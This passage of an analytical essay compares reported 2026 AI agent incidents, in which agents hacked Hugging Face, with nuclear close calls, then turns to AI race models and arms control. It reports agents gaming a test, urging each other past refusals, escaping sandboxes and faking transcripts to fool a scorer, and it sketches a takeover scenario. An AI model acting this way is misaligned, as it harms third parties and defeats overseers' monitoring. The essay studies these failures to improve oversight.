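| Trigger | A failing chip | Agents trying to cheat on a test | Agents trying to pass a test |
| Who noticed | Duty officers, within minutes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI eight days after the attack began | AISI's security staff, after three days |
| What limited it | Sensors that showed no missiles | Many runs ended, for reasons investigators could not explain | The project's maintainer, then AISI's shutdown |
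| Harm | None, though bomber crews started their engines | Stolen code, credentials and some private data | None found |
| Disclosure | Mostly within months, partly after 32 years | Five days by Hugging Face, ten by OpenAI | One week |

Routine work set off the AI incidents, as it did many of the nuclear ones. Repairs also tended to address only the last fault, as they had at NORAD. But unlike a failing chip, OpenAI's agents were actively searching for other ways to cause trouble, so fixing a single fault gave the company about a day of testing.

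The NORAD officers also had a second source of information already running, which OpenAI's responders lacked. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but none was in use during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic likewise admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

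The attack on Hugging Face did more harm than the NORAD alarms, which damaged nothing, but far less was at stake. A few more failures in June 1980 could have led to nuclear war, while it would have taken many more, some of a kind nobody has yet seen, to turn a stolen code repository into a catastrophe.

### Authority to release a model

Gibbons thinks that comparing executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to a president with sole launch authority is helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of placing so much responsibility on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and in polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision to launch.

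An executive deciding whether to release a model has more time than a president deciding whether to launch missiles, and usually more advice. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff who assess new models and their safeguards, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety. However, the advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, so its members are more like the advisers on a president's emergency call than a second officer whose key is needed for a launch. If nobody decides, a missile stays in its silo, whereas a company with a product schedule and a competitor about to launch is already moving towards release.

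The parallel has a larger gap, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was for internal research only, so nobody had to approve a release for the attack to happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a newer system in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The two reviews are something like a second key, but neither would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still at the research stage.

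Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The paper concludes that control must depend mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, because a short review cannot reproduce long tasks on a real network.

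### Locks, second opinions and halt orders

An AI company's closest equivalent to a permissive action link is the protection around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys. Protecting the weights stops unauthorised people from running a model, but it does not restrain a model that authorised staff are running, as they were in every one of the 2026 incidents.

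Other safeguards are meant to cover that case, but testers had turned them off or never applied them. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it supplies to customers, attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. NATO could practise nuclear release procedures with dummy warheads, but no dummy model would show how dangerous the real one is, so developers routinely run their most capable systems with the fewest restraints. AISI did the same, and has since acknowledged that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

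The two-person rule has a partial counterpart in what OpenAI calls auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined. But models with similar training may share the same blind spots, and in July many agents encouraged one another. One agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. A missile crew would have compared the order with a code in a safe. The agents had no way to establish who was entitled to give orders, and OpenAI is now trying to train its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. (A few agents did refuse to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.)

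AI companies could do better than the nuclear forces on alert levels. A nuclear alert readies weapons for use, which makes a false alarm dangerous, whereas an alert in an AI laboratory can stop the work. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A mistaken pause wastes computing time and delays research, so there is good reason to set the threshold low. On 27 June responders did the opposite, letting a suspicious run continue because they did not think stopping it was necessary.

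A halt order is also more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons, where a president who changed his mind would probably be too late. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, by contrast, OpenAI needed several days to find and shut down every version of the models involved. The new system should help with jobs that the company knows about, but it would help less against a copy running somewhere the system did not reach, or against agents that had gained control of the system's own computers.

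### The two pauses

OpenAI's two pauses were larger in scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, and staff used the time to strengthen security. Eight days later, the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

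A model got online again soon after the first round of repairs, which suggests that the repairs were inadequate. Axios' earlier *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already concluded that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. But the company's response had improved. In July it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, while in September it stopped work on its best models for 11 days over what it described as limited access.

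Stopping risky operations was much harder for nuclear forces than it would be for an AI company. The US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after the Goldsboro crash because it feared a surprise attack. If OpenAI shut down its largest projects, it would lose nothing worse than time and money, though those losses are considerable for a company in a close race.

### "Always" and "never" in a company

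For an AI company, the "always" half of the always/never dilemma would mean that models are available when people want them and finish what they are asked to do, while the "never" half would mean that they do not act beyond what people have authorised. Commercial pressure mostly favours "always", because customers want agents that work through long jobs without giving up. Part of that preference is trained into the models. OpenAI had trained its research model for persistence, and the agents that did the most damage were those that kept trying to complete impossible tasks. The company is now changing its training to reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping.

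Speed has a similar effect on the staff. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was making training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To see what such flaws could do, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly. The experiment supports the view that hurried training can produce dangerous behaviour, although Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

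AI companies also have financial reasons to keep going. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. In September both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

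Commercial incentives sometimes support the "never" half too. A product that hacked strangers would drive customers away, and OpenAI had put its best safeguards on the models it sold and its weakest on internal research, which customers do not see. Competition also doesn't explain everything, since AISI has no products and still left internet access on to make a test realistic. Anthropic's April freeze came before any of the summer's incidents, and the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Companies can choose caution under competitive pressure, but they bear the burden themselves and their rivals may benefit.

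### Secrecy and disclosure

The public learned about the AI incidents much sooner than it learned about most nuclear ones. The B-59 submarine incident stayed secret for decades, whereas OpenAI said it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it. Anthropic then found its own incidents because it had read about OpenAI's. Nuclear secrecy prevented rivals from learning from each other in this way.

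AI developers also have far better records. AISI could run Mythos 5 through copies of its test, whereas nobody can rerun Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to see how often he would make it again. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. But AI agents can falsify parts of these records, a weakness that NORAD's logs did not have. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The examples were small and easy to spot, and the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, but similar methods could one day mislead human investigators.

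Disclosure so far has depended on what companies choose to share. OpenAI gave the outside investigators six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts, but limited their work almost entirely to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the full investigation, lists what they could not examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the adequacy of its repairs. An outside opinion would have been most valuable on these points. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, and they disclosed that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

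The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data.

American states have begun to require some reporting. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Nuclear forces never had to report accidents to an outside civilian regulator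 by a deadline.

The reporting duty may not cover the most instructive incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in July, and it is debatable whether agents that falsified records to fool a scorer met the second description. A rule that required injury would also have excluded nearly all the nuclear close calls.

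The laws also cannot make a company notice an incident. OpenAI's staff had seen pieces of the problem since May without connecting them, and a deadline that starts with discovery would not have hurried them.

### Working controls or luck

The AISI incident best supports the view that controls worked. A monitor caught the traffic, staff shut everything down within about an hour, and AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was doing a maintainer's job, so a different one might well have rejected it too. But AISI thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

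It is much harder to credit OpenAI's controls with limiting the attack on Hugging Face. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI raised the alert that led to the attack's discovery. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs stopped then. The agents' aims also mattered, because they were pursuing a better test score and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If they had tried to stay undetected inside OpenAI's network, they would have had weeks to do so.

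Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to find it. Her estimate is a personal impression and, like the estimates of nuclear risk, involves several steps that have never happened. OpenAI has since added monitoring and isolation that would make the first step harder.

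But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The luck interpretation fits the July attack better, because the controls that would probably have caught it were not switched on. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether the newer controls work. Cotra worries that future agents could cover their tracks better and that companies might play down what they find, so a year without reported incidents could mean that containment had improved or that failures had gone unnoticed.

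## Whether AI developers are in an arms race

People often say that AI companies are hurrying because they are in an arms race, but the phrase can describe quite different contests. In a literal arms race, rival states build weapons because each fears the other's, and the race has no natural end. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and several can do well at once. In a race for a single prize, such as a patent, whoever finishes first gets nearly everything.

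The remedies differ too. Two states in an arms race can settle for equal forces, and a government can set rules for every company in a market. A race for a single prize is harder to stop, because competitors have little reason to settle for being level if the next advance decides who wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a defined finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only plausible one they see for AGI is a decisive strategic advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* denies that any finish line exists, since AI develops continuously and competitors can copy each advance. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five contests between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organisations. Dodge and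 Hochberg think the rivalry is really about politics, because the two countries want different world orders and AI gives them power to shape one.

Countries with incompatible aims can compete hard without a finish line. But developers have the most reason to cut back on safety if they believe there is one, whether or not they are right. Most formal models of the race assume a finish line.

### Racing to the precipice

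*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, which later researchers have extended and criticised. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

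A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is large, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions. If µ is close to zero, cutting safety is almost the only way to win, and every team ends up taking no precautions.

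The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams sets its safety at µ/(*en*), up to a limit of 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by *e*, the highest level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so disaster is as likely as success.

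The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety. If skill matters enough in deciding who wins, a larger field can then be safer because a weak team is less likely to win.

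The model's result on information surprised its creators because it implies that ignorance is safest. That would count against Sarah Kreps's hope that rivals could calm a race by letting each other follow their progress. However, *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that information has two opposite effects, since rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety drastically. In this paper's model, public knowledge of capabilities is usually less dangerous than private knowledge, so the theory does not support secrecy as a general rule. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

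The model by Armstrong and colleagues simplifies the race, since teams choose their level of safety only once and only the winner can cause a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer's AI can do harm before anyone has won.

### When two countries would hold back

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two governments would both choose caution. In their model, each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both incur a loss *c*, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, less than one half.

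A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, neither benefits from accelerating alone, and restraint is stable as long as each expects it of the other.

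Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is, because once one country accelerates, both face the full risk and the other gains no safety by holding back. The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If Washington thought *c* was 3 and Beijing thought it was 1, Beijing would accelerate and Washington would follow.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each can now threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and mutual restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. If both sides expect AGI next year, they have little time left to punish cheating, so an agreement based on this threat is easier to reach early. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),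 adds existential and other risks that accumulate over time, and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### A worked example

A small game with invented numbers shows how enmity and trust interact. Two developers each choose to be fast or careful. A fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast winner causes a disaster with probability 0.3 and a careful winner with probability 0.05. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer gets 1 for its own safe win, 1 − *e* for its rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity.

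A fast developer with a careful rival wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, an outcome worth 1 − *e* to the fast developer. The fast developer's expected payoff is 0.56 + 0.19(1 − *e*), or 0.75 − 0.19*e*. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Developer's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
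| Careful | 0.95 − 0.475*e* | 0.75 − 0.56*e* |
| Fast | 0.75 − 0.19*e* | 0.70 − 0.35*e* |

A developer facing a careful rival does better by being careful if 0.20 is greater than 0.285*e*, which means *e* is below about 0.70. A developer facing a fast rival does better by being careful if 0.05 is greater than 0.21*e*, which means *e* is below about 0.24.

When enmity is below 0.24, both developers will be careful whatever they expect of each other, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. When it is above 0.70, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both will be fast, although each would prefer that both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

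When enmity is between 0.24 and 0.70, each developer does best by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. This is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. At an enmity of 0.3, a developer should be careful if it sees at least a 10 per cent chance that its rival will be. That threshold rises to about 49 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and about 72 per cent at 0.6.

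These boundaries depend heavily on the assumptions. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60 per cent of the time, care would be the better choice at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. If a fast winner caused a disaster more than about 41 per cent of the time, there would be no prisoner's dilemma even at an enmity of 1, and two developers who trusted each other could both be careful. People who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore agree on the logic but disagree about how dangerous haste is, or how much it improves a developer's chance of winning.

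*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for the choice of whether to build superintelligence. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country would not want to build alone once the chance of disaster passed 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The essay concedes that each side would still need assurance that the other had stopped.

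A developer may race because it thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's, even if it bears the rival no ill will. Suppose it does not mind who wins, but believes that its own AI would be safe 95 per cent of the time and its rival's 70 per cent, however fast either works. Suppose also that the faster developer wins 80 per cent of the time, and that developers working at the same speed have even chances. Against a fast rival, racing raises the expected chance of a safe outcome from 75 to 82.5 per cent. Against a careful rival, racing raises it from 82.5 to 90 per cent, so the developer will race either way. Anthropic has long defended its work on frontier models by arguing that developers focused on safety should not leave the frontier to others. One company may be right to think itself safer than the rest, but if all of them think so, they will race even without ill will.

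### Safer technology and closer rivals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Hatz's remark that safety work can raise the total risk is based on this model, because states that would have held back deploy the most powerful version once it is safer.

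In the worked game, safety research can make disaster more likely. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and a fast winner causes a disaster half the time. Two developers who trust each other will be careful, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. Safety researchers then reduce a fast winner's chance of causing a disaster from 50 to 30 per cent. Each developer now does better by being fast, whatever the other does, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 30 per cent. Researchers would have to reduce the risk from a fast winner to below 5 per cent to make the world safer than it was at the start.

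Stafford and colleagues also find that beyond a certain point, further improvements in safety always reduce the total risk. Their result is a reason to combine safety research with limits on speed rather than to stop the research, so that developers do not use every gain in safety to go faster.

They also find that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the rivals are close. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on technology that it barely understands, and become more cautious once it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result. The common view, which Hatz repeats in her review, is that a race is most dangerous when the rivals are close. That holds if enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, because the weaker state waits until it has caught up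 before taking risks.

An American policy that kept China a little behind could therefore be more dangerous than either equality or a very long lead. The researchers warn against generalizing too far and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than trying to adjust the gap.

### Two races with no rival

All these models assume that the rival is really competing. Critics who make arguments about AI like those in *The Myth* doubt this, and *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) compares two examples from American history that support their doubt.

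Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After German scientists discovered fission, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support American research. Germany considered a crash programme but decided against one in June 1942. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

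At first, the Americans did not know that there was no German bomb programme to deter. At its peak, the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of US GDP. When scientists in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, Leo Szilárd told Enrico Fermi that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". Joseph Rotblat, another physicist on the project, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no such programme, and resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. One reader of Belfield's essay points out that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed.

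The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

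In 1961, by Ellsberg's account, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, while the United States had about 40. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning them out "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the forecasts had been wrong about intentions as well as numbers, since Soviet leaders could have built many more missiles in that time and had chosen not to. Secrecy had made the mistake harder to correct. Officials had sidelined doubters in the army and navy, and they classified the new estimate above top secret. The American build-up continued despite the new estimate.

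Readers of the essay objected that two selected cases cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield himself had mentioned a case of underestimation, in which American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb and it took four years. Another reader argued that the decision to race Germany was right given what anyone could know in 1939, because a German monopoly would have been so terrible. Belfield largely accepts both points and offers the cases as a warning, not a general pattern.

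The cases are stronger evidence about stopping a race than about starting one. A government that is uncertain about its rival may have good reason to start. But in 1944 and 1961, the work continued even after better information about the rival arrived. A government that starts an AGI project out of fear of China would need to decide beforehand what evidence would make it slow down, and who outside the project would see it.

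### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the United States may be making this mistake again. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies have used this story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation, among other things. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

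People who gain from a claim may still be right, and *Transformer*'s author accepts that some of them sincerely believe it. China's actions are more important evidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI in 2025, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models openly. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on winning would be unlikely to do that.

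Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are on different paths and that neither can achieve true technological dominance. Official Chinese plans give this some support. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but warns that outsiders can't easily tell what such remarks mean.

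Other signs point to real competition. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. Asia Society reports that Chinese models, once estimated to be 12 to 14 months behind American ones, were only two or three months behind by the spring of 2026, even as the United States tightened some of its chip controls.

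Chinese developers have less access to the best chips. Stafford and colleagues write that the United States tightened limits on semiconductor sales to China in 2022, while the Chinese state was investing heavily in making its own. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, warns that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more generating capacity and revives its manufacturing.

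The shortage of chips makes Chinese intentions harder to read. Ellsberg could infer something about Soviet aims in 1961 because the Soviet Union could have built more missiles but had not. A Chinese government that wanted to race but could not get enough chips would look much like one that did not want to race. Public evidence supports the claims that China is competing in AI and that some Chinese companies want superintelligence. It does not show a state project to build it first, but it cannot rule one out if chips become easier to obtain.

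An American sprint to build AGI might also create the rival it was meant to beat, because other countries could feel threatened and start racing too. This is an example of the security dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Rivalry among companies

The evidence of a race is much stronger for American companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and says only money and physical limits restrain either. Abraham and colleagues note that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win the race to AGI. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

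That kind of poaching is typical of a commercial race, whereas Los Alamos did not let its physicists take their knowledge to a competitor. But the AI companies also talk as though only one of them can win, which gives them a reason to take risks that ordinary market share would not justify. The leading developers have also openly made their caution depend on their rivals by reserving the right to relax their safeguards if others do.

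Enmity between the companies ought to be lower than enmity between Washington and Beijing. Investors can own shares in several of them, staff can change employers, and a company that comes second can still sell its products. With the numbers in the worked game, enmity that low could make care the better choice, or make the choice depend on whether the companies trust one another. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, as they might if each would accept restraint provided the others did too. But trust is harder to establish among five companies than between two.

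Unlike the nuclear powers, most of these companies are also subject to one government that can make rules for them all. Such rules could reduce the need for trust, because each company would know that its American rivals faced the same limits. The usual objection is that regulation would help China get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI opposed some regulation, including rules on copyrighted material, on the grounds that it would hurt American chances in the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded basic safety reporting requirements soon after taking office, and that a White House plan titled "Winning the Race" later called for removing barriers to innovation. The evidence for a Chinese sprint is thin, but the fear of one has become a reason not to restrain the race that is plainly under way among American companies.

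## Whether limits on AI could be agreed and verified

A common objection to limits on American AI companies is that China would not accept the same ones. An agreement between the two governments would answer this objection if each could check that the other was complying. In many models of the race, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and verification can strengthen that belief. The nuclear powers spent decades learning which limits rivals will accept and which can be verified.

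### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy began with a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee concluded that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors at a national uranium plant would have to guess what the government meant to do with the plant's output. It wanted an international authority to run every dangerous facility itself. Any country caught running one would then be in breach, whatever purpose it claimed.

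Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations that June, added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before the controls were settled.

The American timetable would have required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors and stop their bomb project while the United States kept its monopoly, and the Soviet one would have required the United States to disarm before it could verify that anyone else was complying. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

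Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study of these years that Hatz reviews, conclude that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that this support may be weak or cynical. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Better inspection methods would probably not have saved the plan, because neither government would accept the position it would be in when the plan was half carried out.

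### After the Cuban missile crisis

During the crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States and the Soviet Union had hoped to ban underground nuclear tests as well. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that by early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Each visit would have given some assurance but also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and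 they left underground tests out of the treaty.

Suppose seismometers recorded ten ambiguous tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 70 per cent chance. If there were two secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 53 per cent with three visits and 93 per cent with seven. But if better instruments reduced the ambiguous tremors to three, three visits would cover them all. Science could narrow the gap between the two positions, but as Daley says, both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

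The hotline and the test ban are the best evidence that close calls produce cooperation, although the Cuban missile crisis only helped forward test ban talks that had begun in 1958, after radioactive fallout alarmed the public in many countries. Other close calls led to less cooperation. The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 produced no new agreement, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the Senate never approved the arms treaty that President Carter had signed earlier that year. Soviet officials kept the 1983 satellite alarm secret, so it could not influence anyone abroad. Five years after the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, Washington and Moscow agreed to build a joint centre for sharing warning data, but they never opened it.

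A close call seems most likely to help two governments agree on limits when both know about it, both feel endangered by the same thing, and someone already has a proposal. The AI incidents of July 2026 became public within weeks, so they met the first condition much faster than most nuclear incidents did.

### Limits that each side could see

Several important nuclear agreements were not responses to any particular close call. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly because they feared that many more countries would soon have the bomb. The treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced the bomb, along with a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament.

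In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Each also promised to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war, or about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they created such a risk. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and both gained from every warning the other sent.

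The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty on missile defences in 1972 and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The negotiators limited silos and submarines because each side could count them by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. But limiting only the parts of an arsenal that are easy to count can push competition into the others. The freeze did not cover warheads, which could not be counted by satellite, and both countries soon added thousands by fitting several to each missile.

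Counting what was inside required inspectors on site. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each country's inspectors watch the other destroy missiles and keep a permanent post at a factory gate there. Soviet leaders had treated inspection as espionage forty years earlier, but by 1987 they wanted the agreement enough to accept inspections.

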